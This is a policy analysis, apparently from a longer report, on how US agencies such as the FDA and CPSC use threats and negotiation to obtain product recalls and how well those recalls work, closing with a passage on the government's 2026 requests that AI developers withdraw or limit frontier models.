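Companies in this position struggle to get a court to review the threat. If they comply, there is nothing left to dispute. If they refuse and sue, the FDA argues that a warning letter is not a final decision and that the case is premature, and judges have usually agreed. Noah found only one exception involving the freeze on government purchases. In 1992 a federal court in Maryland let a company, Den-Mat, challenge the agency because the freeze amounted to a seizure of its products. His later *Governance by the Backdoor*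 (2014) covers both the threats the FDA makes when enforcing the law and the conditions it attaches to licences.

In the best-known defence of threats, *Agency Threats*, the Columbia law professor Tim Wu (2011) argued that they can be better than binding rules when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. A rule made too early may rest on poor guesses and stay in force for years. If the agency does nothing, an industry may settle into harmful habits before the public has any say. A threat is quick, and the agency can drop it if it proves unnecessary. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in mature industries, and he presumed that threats were abusive if an agency used them to get around explicit limits set by Congress.

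Brito replies that an agency facing uncertainty has more choices than Wu allows. It can investigate, hold workshops, ask for public comment or use emergency rulemaking. An official who knows too little to write a good rule also knows too little to make a good threat, and a mistaken threat harms the companies that obey it just as a mistaken rule would.

Brito thinks that one of Wu's own examples shows the danger. In 2004 Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech setting out four "Internet Freedoms" that he expected companies to respect. The next year the commission investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company quickly agreed to stop and to pay $15,000, without admitting a violation. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FCC lacked the authority to enforce a policy based largely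 on the same principles against a bigger company, Comcast. The FCC might well have been unable to enforce its demand on Madison River in court either.

Wu's other safeguard is that a company can refuse, which forces the agency to take formal action. Brito offers a counterexample in Buckyballs, the magnets sold by Maxfield and Oberton. In July 2012 the CPSC gave the company two weeks to propose a plan. The company sent one at 4 p.m. on the last day, and the agency filed its complaint the next morning. By then staff had contacted the big retailers, who according to Zucker had 48 hours to say whether they would stop selling the magnets. The company got the formal process Wu describes, but only after losing much of its business. Eleven other manufacturers and importers had agreed to the agency's demands immediately.

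Brito's argument about procedure is strong, because the retailers had little reason to defend someone else's product and no judge had found the magnets defective. His argument about safety is weaker. He puts the risk at about one injury for every 100,000 sets sold, based on the 22 cases in the CPSC's complaint, but the agency's later counts were much higher. Waiting for a ruling would also have meant harm to children who swallowed magnets in the meantime.

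The objection has much less force against the FDA's letters to food companies. Congress requires the agency to send them, and the law allows the order they threaten, with a prompt hearing. Wu's distinction between new and settled industries is not much help here, because food production is as settled as any industry. Urgency is a better justification for threatening a recall order, since an agency may need to act on a contaminated batch before anyone has all the facts.

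AI development changes rapidly and its facts are unsettled, so it is much closer to the conditions Wu had in mind. Brito's worry would also apply more strongly, because officials could make demands with no clear statute behind them.

Much depends on how precisely the law defines what an agency may demand. Sperry (2026), in *The New Jawboning*, describes how FCC chairman Brendan Carr publicly threatened broadcasters over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, the renewal of their licences and alleged "fake news". The FCC can invoke a broad "public interest" standard, which Sperry argues lets officials influence what people broadcast without appearing to censor it. Daniels had already listed the power to revoke a broadcast licence among his regulatory nukes. A recall threat is easier to check, because a laboratory can test for Salmonella and a company that doubts the result can test its own stock. It is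 harder to say what would prove that a television programme is against the public interest.

*Ruling by bullying*, an article on internet regulation, draws a related distinction between threats to enforce an existing law and threats to make a new one. It finds similar problems in both, because the public wants officials to be effective but also wants to prevent abuse. Still, a company facing an enforcement threat can ask its lawyers what the law requires, while a company threatened with an unwritten rule has to guess how strict it would be and whether it would pass.

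Stronger formal powers can sometimes protect companies from informal pressure. An agency that can issue an order, subject to a prompt hearing, has less need to frighten a company's customers or suppliers. The hearing lets the company answer the evidence before the damage to its business is complete.

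## When does the threat fail to bring a recall?

A company has little reason to give in to a recall threat if the agency cannot reach it, if it expects officials to back down, or if it thinks a court will overturn the order. Peloton, which had a famous brand and other products to protect, recalled its treadmill without an order. A seller in China with an unknown brand may have nothing in the United States that an agency can threaten. The CPSC has had so much trouble with such sellers that in 2026 it revived its power to sue over an imminent hazard.

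### Sellers outside the country

Several of these disputes concern immersion heaters, which are metal tubes with a heating element inside that people plug in and lower into a bucket, bath or pool. Without water to carry the heat away, the tube can overheat within minutes, and its plastic parts may catch fire.

In June 2025 the CPSC warned people to stop using Laboomkey heaters, which were sold on Amazon. The CPSC (2025) knew of 81 reports of these heaters igniting, melting, smoking or overheating, including at least 31 fires. The importer, Changsha Yiruituo Trade, was in contact with the agency but refused to conduct a recall and objected to the warning. The CPSC told owners to throw the heaters away and not to expect a remedy, because the company was refusing to cooperate. Another Chinese company, Ningbo Ocean International Trading, did not answer when the agency asked it for information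 and a recall. Its heaters had caused at least 11 fires, according to the CPSC's *Electric Water Heaters*.

The worked example in the previous section helps to explain these refusals. If no American court can make a company pay, an ordered recall costs it almost nothing, so it has little reason to agree to a voluntary one even when an order is certain. Bad publicity is not much of a threat either, because few people shop for a $35 heater by brand, and a seller with a bad reputation can probably list the same goods under a new brand name. Maxfield and Oberton also put itself out of reach when it dissolved, but the CPSC could at least pursue its former chief executive.

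The agency can still act against the goods. Potomac Law, which advises companies on product safety, reports more inspections at ports, more warnings issued without a company's agreement, and a new requirement that importers of regulated products file safety certificates electronically. These measures may keep the next shipment out, but they don't help people who already own a heater and never see the warning.

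### The Lakkzoom lawsuit

On 22 July 2026 the Department of Justice sued the companies behind another brand of heater, Lakkzoom, on behalf of the CPSC. It sued under Section 12, the imminent hazard provision, so a federal judge will decide whether to order a recall. The defendants are the manufacturer, Cixi Miaojie Electrical Appliance, and the importer and seller, Changsha Jiayi Tianzhuo Trading. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026), Americans bought more than 98,000 of the heaters, at $20 to $40 each, through a large online marketplace that the government does not name.

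Buyers began describing fires in their reviews on that marketplace in late 2022. The CPSC has identified at least 235 fire-related incidents, or about one for every 417 heaters sold. The true rate is probably higher, because some people will have thrown away a burnt heater without writing a review. A woman in Minnesota had been heating her hot tub for two and a half hours when it exploded into flames, and a fireboat on a nearby lake helped hose down the trees. Other fires damaged baths, a shower and a swimming pool ladder. None of the incidents the government describes killed or seriously injured anyone, so the government's claim of an imminent risk of death depends on how easily the fires could have spread.

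In the laboratory, CPSC staff hung three heaters in the air above cheesecloth and plugged them in. Flames came out of each after about a minute, and the cloth caught fire within about two and a half minutes. Staff also stood heaters in plastic buckets with different amounts of water. With a quarter of the tube under water, both models they tested burned through or over the side of the bucket in less than five minutes. One model did the same with 45 per cent of the tube under water. The government reports no fires in the tests at 62 and 83 per cent, but several buyers wrote that their heaters had caught fire while fully submerged.

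The heaters carried warnings against using them without water, which gives the sellers an obvious defence. The government replies that people would not learn from wording such as "Burning when lack of water" that the heater itself can start a fire. The sellers also advertised up to three hours of continuous use. In that time the owner is likely to leave, and enough water may evaporate to expose part of the tube. The CPSC's Commissioners had used a similar argument about foreseeable misuse against Zen Magnets.

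The government also has an argument against the heaters that it did not have against the magnets, because a heater can have a cut-out that switches it off when it is not under water. Other companies sell heaters with this feature at a similar price, and those the CPSC tested did not ignite. The Lakkzoom sellers had also advertised their heaters as certified to UL 499, a voluntary safety standard, but both models failed a CPSC test based on it.

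The government has asked the judge to:

- declare the heaters imminently hazardous;
- stop the companies from selling them or importing more;
- make the companies notify the public and every known buyer, in words the government approves;
- order a recall with full refunds.

If every buyer claimed a refund, the total would be between $2 million and $4 million. It is doubtful that the companies would pay. Arnold & Porter thought the practical effect of a government win was unclear, because nobody knows whether the defendants have any presence in the United States. The companies seem to have lawyers, who did not immediately respond to questions for CBS News' *DOJ sues 2 Chinese companies over immersion water heaters*.

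An order could be useful even if the sellers ignored it. Once it was issued, federal law would prohibit anyone from selling or importing the heaters, including the marketplace, which has stored them in its American warehouses. The marketplace also presumably knows who bought the heaters and could contact the buyers directly.

Neither the CPSC nor the Department of Justice has said publicly whether officials asked for a voluntary recall first. They may well have, since the CPSC's plan for fiscal 2026 gave priority to imminent hazard cases against companies unwilling to recall their products.

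The complaint contains no request for a temporary order while the case is pending. By late November 2026, four months after the filing, neither agency appears to have announced a ruling, a settlement or a recall. Serving court papers on companies in China can take months, which may explain some of the delay. Meanwhile, owners have had to rely on a CPSC (2026) warning, published the day of the suit, to stop using the heaters and dispose of them.

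### Making Amazon answer for its sellers

When a foreign seller refuses to recall a product, the CPSC can also turn to the company that stored and delivered it, because Section 15 of the Act covers distributors as well as manufacturers. In July 2021 the Commission authorised a complaint against Amazon over products that other companies had sold through Fulfilment by Amazon, a programme in which Amazon stores sellers' stock, packs and ships the orders, and handles returns. The products included faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that did not meet flammability standards.

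Amazon had already told buyers that the products were hazardous and offered them store credit, according to Engadget's *Amazon wants the Consumer Product Safety Commission deemed 'unconstitutional'*. The CPSC wanted it to do more. Amazon argued that the law should treat it as a logistics company, not a distributor, because it neither made nor owned the goods.

An administrative law judge ruled that Amazon was a distributor and had to take steps that included recalls. Both sides appealed to the CPSC's Commissioners, who unanimously decided against Amazon in July 2024. The agency issued its final order in January 2025. The order required Amazon to refund the full price to any buyer who could prove they had destroyed or disposed of the product, and to send the agency monthly progress reports for five years, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), a consumer group.

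Amazon sued two months later, but on 24 November 2026 the federal district court in Maryland rejected its challenge without a trial. The CPSC said its orders covered more than 400,000 products. Amazon said it was reviewing its options and had already carried out many of the remedies (Morningstar, *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders*, 2026). The ruling came five years and four months after the Commission authorised the complaint, and an appeal could add more time.

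The ruling lets the CPSC bypass some foreign sellers. If Amazon has shipped a dangerous heater from its own warehouse, the agency can now demand the recall from Amazon, an American company with the money for refunds and a list of the buyers. Amazon could still refuse, and the CPSC would then need a new case, because the 2025 order covers only the products in the original complaint. But Amazon would find another five years of litigation harder to justify after losing on the main legal question.

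The ruling does not help with goods that sellers post to customers themselves, and one district court's decision does not bind other courts. The ruling also came too late for the Lakkzoom suit. The marketplace in that case ran a similar fulfilment programme, but the government sued only the two Chinese companies. Adding the marketplace in July 2026 would have meant arguing a question still before the court in Maryland.

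### Companies that expect the agency to back down

A company that officials could legally order to recall a product may still refuse a voluntary recall if it expects them to lose interest or their successors to have different priorities. The CPSC has given companies some reason to expect this. When Laboomkey's importer refused a recall in 2025, the agency's public response was a warning.

Amazon also had reason to hope that the government would soften its position. It sued soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and Engadget expected his administration to side with the company against the agency in some way. By December 2025 the two sides were discussing a settlement. According to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026), the judge extended the CPSC's deadline for its next brief to April so that talks could continue. If they had settled, the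 case might have ended like Buckyballs, with the agency accepting much less than it had sought.

But the talks evidently failed, and the government defended the order and won. Peter Feldman, the CPSC's acting chairman since January 2025, has been a Commissioner since 2018, so he was in office when the Commission ruled unanimously against Amazon. He would have been giving up a position he had supported. A company that waits for new officials has to guess whether they will disagree with the old ones, and Amazon may have guessed wrong.

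Feldman has also tried to make companies take the threat of a lawsuit seriously. The CPSC (2026) has set up a task force to find suitable cases for Section 12. Potomac Law thinks this significantly changes recall negotiations, because a company that refuses can no longer assume it will face only an administrative case lasting years. But law firms that sell recall advice have an interest in stressing the danger, and Lakkzoom is a weak test because the two sellers may not contest the case. If they don't, an American manufacturer would learn little from a win about how a judge would interpret "imminent" after hearing the manufacturer's own experts. A judge might well ask why a hazard was imminent in July 2026 if buyers had been reporting fires since 2022.

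Companies have less reason to doubt that the CPSC will punish late reporting. In the summer of 2026 the agency announced a settlement of nearly $17 million with Johnson Health Tech Trading, whose treadmills could speed up or stop without warning. According to MSLaw's *Recapping a Busy Few Weeks at the Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the company had received nearly 900 reports, at least 71 of them involving injuries, by the time it recalled the treadmill in October 2022. It had twice changed how it made the machine to reduce the hazard, but had not reported the problem to the agency as the law required. The penalty came almost four years after the recall. A company that reports on time and then refuses a recall would not face such a penalty.

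Staff cuts may also make the CPSC's threats less convincing. Its full-time staff fell about 16 per cent, from 546 in 2024 to an estimated 459 in 2026, according to a Consumer Reports investigation described in Scripps News' *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog*. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* found that former employees fear the agency is weaker than ever. A CPSC spokesperson replied that the agency was issuing more recalls, warnings and takedown notices than ever before. Both accounts could be right, because a warning takes far less work than a contested trial. A smaller agency could publish a record number of warnings and still struggle to fight a company like Amazon for five years.

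### Doubts about the agency itself

In 2025 President Trump removed three Commissioners whom Joe Biden had nominated. By law, a president can remove Commissioners before their seven-year terms end only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Boyle v. Trump* reports that the three sued on 21 May 2025 and lists the case as ongoing. Two months earlier, Amazon (2025) had named the lead plaintiff, Mary Boyle, as a defendant in its lawsuit, along with Feldman and another Commissioner, Douglas Dziak.

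By August 2026 Feldman was the only Commissioner left, and the CPSC had no quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a valid vote. Without one it could not make safety rules or vote on enforcement actions, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026). The administration had also signalled plans to abolish the CPSC as an independent agency and give its work to the Department of Health and Human Services. A company facing a recall request had reason to wonder whether the agency would still exist by the time of a hearing.

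Yet the CPSC went ahead with the Lakkzoom suit and announced the Johnson settlement during this period. If the Lakkzoom sellers defend the case, they could ask who had the authority to approve the suit. It is unclear how much this argument would help them, since the Department of Justice filed the suit in the name of the United States.

The CPSC regained its quorum on 8 September 2026, when Brien Lorenze took office three weeks after Karen Sessions (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). All three members are now Republican appointees. On 10 November Trump nominated Feldman as permanent chairman and for another seven-year term. Companies can therefore expect the current policy to continue for some time, though Sessions and Lorenze may not share all of Feldman's priorities.

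Some companies object to how Congress designed the agency. Amazon argued that Commissioners' strong protection against dismissal was unconstitutional, and that the Commission acted as "judge, jury, and prosecutor" in its own cases. Zen Magnets had made a narrower complaint, that particular Commissioners were biased against it. Trump's removal of Commissioners made Amazon's argument about dismissal much weaker, because he was by then treating Commissioners as removable, but it did not address the complaint that the Commission judges its own cases.

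The Maryland court dismissed Amazon's whole complaint, so neither objection freed the company from the order. But a judge can reject a claim like this without approving the agency's structure, for example by finding that the alleged flaw made no difference to the company. So other companies may try the same arguments, particularly in other courts.

Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC and Amazon* points out that the CPSC also won shortly after the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The CPSC had to argue that Amazon was a distributor without that help, so its victory should give it more leverage in future negotiations than a win under *Chevron* would have.

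Section 12 avoids the complaint that the Commission judges its own cases, because a federal judge hears the evidence from the start. If companies keep attacking the in-house procedure, the CPSC will have another reason to go to court instead. It would have to prove more there, though, because a substantial risk of injury is not enough under Section 12.

If the removals stand, companies may also see the White House as a better place to complain than a court. A Commissioner whom the president can dismiss at any time has good reason to listen when the president's staff call about a case. That could weaken the agency's threats against companies with political friends, and perhaps strengthen them against companies whose products the administration dislikes, such as cheap foreign imports. There is little evidence of this so far. The CPSC has gone after Chinese sellers, as the administration wanted,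 but it also kept fighting Amazon.

### Which companies end up facing an order?

Companies that face an order or a lawsuit tend to gain little from a regulator's goodwill. Triangle Pharmanaturals, the kratom seller, was a new company, and Maxfield and Oberton sold only magnets. The Lakkzoom sellers may have no American assets to lose.

Amazon is a different case because it has a reputation to protect and deals with the CPSC all the time. Refunds on 400,000 cheap products are a small expense for a company of its size. Being classed as a distributor under the Act is far more serious, because the CPSC could then hold it responsible for any dangerous product in the programme. Amazon therefore had reason to fight even if its legal fees exceeded the refunds.

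The few recall orders are a poor guide to what happens when an agency asks an ordinary company for a recall, because a company willing to obey an order would usually have agreed to a recall before the order was issued. Triangle's missed deadline after the FDA's order therefore does not show that companies generally ignore orders. Zen Magnets was unusually determined, and a company with several products and a few large retailers would probably have given up much sooner.

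Counting only the recalls would overstate how often the threat works. Laboomkey's importer and Ningbo Ocean refused, and their cases produced neither a recall nor an order. To measure the threat's success rate, a researcher would have to follow every request an agency made in a given year to its outcome, whether that was a recall, a warning, a lawsuit or nothing.

The agencies also choose which companies to pursue. For its first Section 12 case in decades, the CPSC had hundreds of fire reports, laboratory tests in which heaters burst into flames within about a minute, and sellers who had advertised a safety certification their products did not deserve. Officials rarely have evidence that good. When they are less sure of winning, they have more reason to accept a smaller recall or issue a warning, and those cases never reach a judge.

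## How well do negotiated recalls protect people?

Negotiated recalls work much better while a product is still in warehouses and shops than after it has reached people's homes. They also depend on a willing company. When a food company resisted, the FDA sometimes let the talks run for months. The CPSC often needs months of investigation before it can start negotiating. Ordered recalls have been so rare that it is hard to say whether they would do better.

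### The four-day average and the ten-month delay

The FDA has long told the public that food recalls occur, on average, within four calendar days of the discovery of a problem. Scott Gottlieb, then its commissioner, repeated the figure in a December 2017 statement responding to an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), who had found a delay of ten months.

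For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017), auditors examined 30 voluntary recalls. Half of them took at least a month to begin after the FDA learned that the product might be hazardous. Two companies began before the FDA knew of any problem, while the slowest took 303 days. The two sides had measured different things:

| | FDA | HHS Office of Inspector General |
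|---|---|---|
| Recalls covered | Food recalls from the same period that followed a problem the FDA found out about | 30 of the 1,557 food recalls reported between October 2012 and May 2015, chosen for risk factors such as delay, scope and media coverage |
| Start of the delay | Discovery of the problem; the FDA did not explain how it dated this | The day the FDA first heard that the product might be hazardous, taken from the recall files |
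| Average delay | Less than four days, and less than three for the most dangerous products | 57 days, with a median of 29 |

Both averages could be right. The 30 recalls took about 1,710 days in total. Spread over all 1,557 recalls, that adds only 1.1 days to the average, so the overall figure could still be under four days if most other companies acted almost immediately.

The FDA called the 30 cases "extreme outliers". The auditors replied that, according to the FDA's database, a third of them had begun within two days. They also doubted that the agency could calculate a reliable average, because the database had no field for the date it learned of a hazard. The database also had the wrong start date for 11 of the 30 recalls. One date was 89 days too early because a coordinator had entered the day the company began discussing a recall. The average delay for the 30 recalls was 33 days in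 the database and 57 in the files.

The auditors' method has its own bias because they started counting at the first sign of a hazard, when the FDA might not yet have known which products were affected. Some of the 57 days therefore went on necessary investigation. The 303-day case was also a legal dispute over whether the company Nutrex could sell supplements containing the stimulant DMAA. But the delay still exposed people to the product, because Nutrex gave away free samples for more than eight months after the FDA's warning letter.

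The FDA has since reported faster recalls. The average fell from four days in 2016 to about two in 2019, according to a 2019 statement reprinted in Food Manufacturing's *FDA Releases Statement on FSMA Progress*, though the agency cautioned that this might not be a meaningful trend. The FDA's *Food Safety Modernization Act Report Measures* page still gives four days, again without a method. In 2019 the FDA also began to track the time between the start of a serious recall and the company's press release. That measure would not count five months that a company spent arguing before the recall began.

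### Why the FDA's threat sometimes came late

A long negotiation can delay a recall for months, as it did with the nut butter maker nSpired Natural Foods. FDA inspectors found Salmonella in its plant on 7 March 2014, and two weeks later the agency learned that the strain matched samples from two patients. The company recalled its products on 19 August, 165 days after inspectors found the contamination. At least 14 people fell ill, most of them before the inspection, but laboratories were still finding matching cases in June.

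FDA officials considered using the mandatory recall power on 15 August, and the company agreed to a voluntary recall at about the same time. It is unclear whether the company knew they were considering an order. The FDA could not have ordered a recall that day anyway, because its procedures require its scientists to first complete a health hazard evaluation of how dangerous the product is. They did not finish this one until almost two months after the recall.

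Fourteen of the 30 recalls needed a new evaluation, and in 12 of those the company started its recall before the scientists had finished. In these 12 cases, the median evaluation came 111 days after the FDA learned of the hazard. The three days the FDA took to order Triangle's kratom recall therefore cover only the last part of the process, and a company that knows how long the earlier steps can take has less reason to hurry.

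The HHS Office of Inspector General found several causes of delay. FDA staff took 34 days on average to send the alert that starts an evaluation, though they were supposed to send it within 24 hours of learning of a planned recall. Some believed they needed "water tight" evidence, although the law requires only a reasonable probability of serious harm. Companies were also slow to hand over information, so a company can delay a mandatory order by withholding the evidence for it.

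In April 2016 the FDA set up a team of senior officials, known as SCORE, to decide the hardest cases. An official said in FDA's *Strategic Coordinated Oversight of Recall Execution (SCORE)* that such delays were unacceptable, but that the average recall had begun in less than a week. Gottlieb credited the team with speeding up action on contaminated powdered milk, soy nut butter and hummus, among other foods. The auditors also wanted fixed deadlines for raising a recall with a company and for starting the mandatory procedure if it refused.

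### How long the CPSC takes

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the CPSC's defect cases in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020). In 78 of 131 cases from 2016 to 2019, staff took more than three months to reach a preliminary determination, the step that normally comes before recall talks. In six cases, they took more than a year.

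In fiscal 2019 the CPSC aimed to make 65 per cent of these determinations within 85 business days of opening a case. It managed 12.5 per cent, partly because of a government shutdown that winter. The agency's target for agreeing on a remedy is another 90 business days, so a case that just met both targets would take about eight months.

These figures leave out any time before the CPSC opens a case, so they would not include the more than two years in which Peloton received reports about its treadmill before telling the agency.

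Forcing a recall takes even longer than negotiating one. GAO counted six administrative cases for mandatory recalls since 2010. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven years. CPSC officials told GAO that they therefore pursue mandatory recalls only as a last resort.

### Recalls that cover too little

A company can agree to a recall and still leave dangerous products on sale. In July 2014 Virginia officials told the FDA that they had found Listeria bacteria in a cheese made by Oasis Brands. Three days later the company recalled cheese with the same expiry date. In August FDA inspectors found the same strain in the plant, and the owner agreed to suspend production and distribution temporarily. But in late September the owner, who knew of positive tests, had more cheese packed, and the company shipped 3,332 units that might have been contaminated.

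Oasis did not recall all the affected cheese until 17 October, 81 days after the first warning. At least nine people fell ill, including an infant who died, and the CDC linked two lost pregnancies to the outbreak. The owner later went to prison for 15 months. An order to stop distribution would have been easier to enforce than a promise, but shipping contaminated food was already a crime, so an order might not have stopped someone willing to do it.

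The CPSC often asks for less than a recall. From 2016 to 2019 it sent companies 9,443 notices about products that broke specific safety rules. Companies agreed to its proposed remedy in 81 per cent of cases, but only 2.6 per cent of the proposals involved a recall from consumers, and 1.7 per cent a recall from distributors. The rest asked companies to correct future production, in some cases after stopping sales. These smaller requests partly explain the high rate of agreement. Many of the violations concerned labels or certificates, and inspectors found most of them in import checks, so a recall would often have been pointless. But a fifth of the notices concerned lead in children's products.

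Both agencies also struggle to check that companies do what they agreed to. In a voluntary food recall, the FDA can ask for progress reports but cannot require them, and seven of the 30 companies never sent any. Its order to Triangle, however, required weekly reports. The FDA planned to check 160 of the 1,598 businesses that had received the recalled USPlabs supplements, but assigned only 16 checks. In another supplement recall, over undeclared allergens, checks found the product still on sale in three shops about ten months after the company announced the recall.

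The CPSC's agreements require monthly reports, but GAO found that a quarter of companies sent fewer than half of them. CPSC staff also had no clear rule for deciding how many shops or customers to check. They made 20 checks on a recall of about 1,800 products linked to two injuries, but only 15 on a recall of more than 217,000 products linked to 115 injuries. More mandatory orders would not fix this unless the agencies had enough staff to check compliance.

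### Does a company's say in the announcement weaken it?

A company that agrees to a recall gets a say in the announcement, can often avoid admitting a defect, and can propose a cheaper remedy. Peloton, for example, offered to move treadmills to another room for owners who didn't want a refund, and Zucker settled the Buckyballs case while still denying that the magnets were hazardous.

The clearest drawback of negotiated recalls is delay. CPSC officials and outside experts told GAO that the agency's duty to let a company comment in advance can slow agreement on the wording of a recall notice. There is less evidence that the final wording is weak. Peloton's agreed announcement was in one way stronger than the warning the CPSC had issued alone 18 days earlier. The warning had to include Peloton's claim that it was inaccurate, while the announcement included an apology from the chief executive.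 Owners deciding whether to stop using their treadmills would probably find the agency easier to believe once Peloton had stopped contradicting it.

A company's denial of any defect can make it harder for injured customers to win compensation, but it need not confuse other owners if the notice describes the danger clearly. How much the company spends on publicity and what it leaves out of the notice may matter more. The Buckyballs settlement allowed $75,000 for publicity, or three cents for each set sold. Food recall notices have not always helped shoppers tell whether they bought the product. FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb later promised to name the shops that sold it in some cases.

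Researchers could test the effect of the wording by comparing how owners respond to notices agreed with the company and to warnings the agency wrote alone. This would be difficult because warnings issued without the company's cooperation usually come with no refund, so nobody counts how many people act on them.

### How many products come back

The CPSC judges a recall by its correction rate, the share of recalled products that the company has refunded, replaced or repaired. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall rate of 65 per cent for 865 closed defect cases. The rate is high partly because it includes products that companies retrieved from their warehouses, distributors and shops.

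Registria (2018) reported CPSC data with much lower correction rates, 6 per cent for recalls that companies announced only by press release and 50 per cent for those in which they contacted buyers directly by post, phone or email. Registria sells brands a service for registering and contacting their buyers, so it had an interest in the comparison. The gap also exaggerates the effect of direct contact, because companies that know who their buyers are probably sell more expensive products, which people are more likely to return.

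A high overall correction rate can hide a poor response from the public. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 heaters, of which 630 are still in warehouses and shops. It retrieves all of those, but only 22 of the 370 in people's homes, or 6 per cent. The correction rate is 65 per cent, yet 348 families still have a dangerous heater. The rate would have been much lower if the company had agreed to the recall a year later, after selling the remaining stock.

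The correction rate can also make a recall look less effective than it was. GAO gives the example of a cheap toy from a fast food meal, which parents may throw away instead of returning for a replacement. That removes the danger, but the company can't count it as a correction. Owners throwing the magnets away may explain some of the low response to the Buckyballs refund offer, though owners also had to return most of the magnets for a full refund. GAO recommended that the CPSC develop other measures, such as the number of buyers a company contacts directly.

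### Speed or better terms?

In the bargaining model, an agency can get an earlier recall by accepting one that costs the company less. Whether this protects people depends on how long an order would take and how much more it would achieve. Suppose that 100,000 products are in people's homes, each lasts five years, and one in 10,000 injures somebody each year. Suppose also that a negotiated recall gets 20 per cent back at once, while an ordered recall gets 50 per cent back later.

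| Outcome | Injuries over five years |
|---|---|
| No recall | 50 |
| Negotiated recall at once | 40 |
| Ordered recall after one year | 30 |
| Ordered recall after three years | 40 |
| Ordered recall after four years | 45 |

With these numbers, the agency should hold out for an order if it can get one in less than three years, and otherwise take the deal. If the company would keep selling the product during the case, the agency should accept an even weaker deal. The weakest assumption is that an order would get more products back than a negotiated recall would. Nobody has shown this, and a company that doesn't know who its buyers are cannot contact them directly even under an order.

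People eat most food within weeks or months, so a recall that comes five months late may retrieve little of it. A long negotiation therefore undermines an FDA recall more than a CPSC one. The FDA also has less reason than the CPSC to tolerate delay, since it can issue an order within days once its scientists have finished their evaluation.

### The case for more orders

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, analysed 2021 recalls, argued that they often came too late, and called for a stronger CPSC. Its *Safe at Home* (2025) links products recalled in 2024 to 869 injuries and 15 deaths, but the group could not say how many of the injuries happened because recalls took months or years. Some of these people were hurt before anyone could have recognised the hazard, and others may have kept using a product after its recall.

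Consumer Reports linked at least 28 infant deaths between 2012 and 2018 to nursing pillows and loungers, according to U.S. PIRG's *Why the CPSC can't do enough to protect consumers from dangerous products*. Some of the deaths involved products made by the Boppy Company, which did not recall its newborn loungers until 2021.

Consumer groups want more orders, and they also want agencies to warn the public sooner and companies to prepare for recalls in advance. Participants in a 2017 CPSC workshop, including companies and consumer groups, asked for less time between a report and the recall announcement and for published correction rates, according to CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Consolidated Notes* (2018).

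The agencies reply that cooperation is faster. *Statement from FDA Associate Commissioner for Regulatory Affairs Melinda K. Plaisier* describes voluntary recalls as typically the quickest way to get harmful products off the market. This is clearly true for the CPSC, given how long its cases take. It is also true for the FDA when companies are willing, as the large majority are, but that does not justify months of talks with a company like nSpired.

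Comparing the results of ordered and voluntary recalls would not show which kind protects people better. All 30 recalls in the inspector general's audit were voluntary, and the FDA reports only one mandatory order to date. Triangle had withheld its records and Zen Magnets had fought a recall for years, so if their ordered recalls went badly, the cause might be the companies rather than the orders.

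It is more useful to compare what the same company did before and after a formal threat. Kasel and USPlabs both recalled their products within days of receiving a notification of opportunity. These are only two cases, and USPlabs also faced new medical evidence, but they suggest that the FDA could shorten its worst delays by finishing its evaluations earlier and sending more of these letters. Few companies would then need an order. Gottlieb promised in 2018 to use the mandatory recall power more, according to Food Manufacturing's *FDA Commissioner Issues Statement on Effort to Make More Robust Use of Mandatory Recall Authority*, but the FDA's reports for the following years, which do not cover fiscal 2023, show no letters.

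The CPSC has no equivalent letter, so it has turned to public warnings. GAO counted four warnings issued without a company's agreement in about a year from October 2019, up from two in the previous decade. Three of the four Commissioners supported using them. The fourth worried that the agency might use them to embarrass a company or gain leverage in negotiations.

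## Has the US government already obtained AI pauses this way?

In June 2026 the US government got two AI companies to hold back powerful new models. It issued an order to Anthropic, which then switched off two models already in use, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another. The request to OpenAI is the closer match to a voluntary recall. Neither the order nor the request included a pause in training. The pauses in training came later that summer, and the companies announced them on their own.

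### What an AI developer can pause

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To train one, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through its computers, which gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer can then use the model internally and sell access to it through a website, an app or an API (a software interface that lets other programs send requests to the model). Customers usually don't receive the weights.

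A pause can therefore stop public access, internal use or training. Stopping public access prevents customers from misusing the model, but the developer keeps the weights and can continue training a successor. A government worried about hackers using the model has good reason to ask for that kind of pause. If it is worried about the next model's capabilities, it needs the developer to stop training.

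A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers far more easily than a manufacturer can recall a treadmill, because customers don't have to respond to a notice or return anything. Anthropic cut off every user within five hours of receiving its order. It could restore access just as easily, so both sides could treat the withdrawal as temporary. A developer can't withdraw a model this way once people have downloaded its weights, because it can't delete their copies.

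### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes the Claude family of models. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. It considered Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could repair their own systems. About 40 more software companies got access later.

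On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

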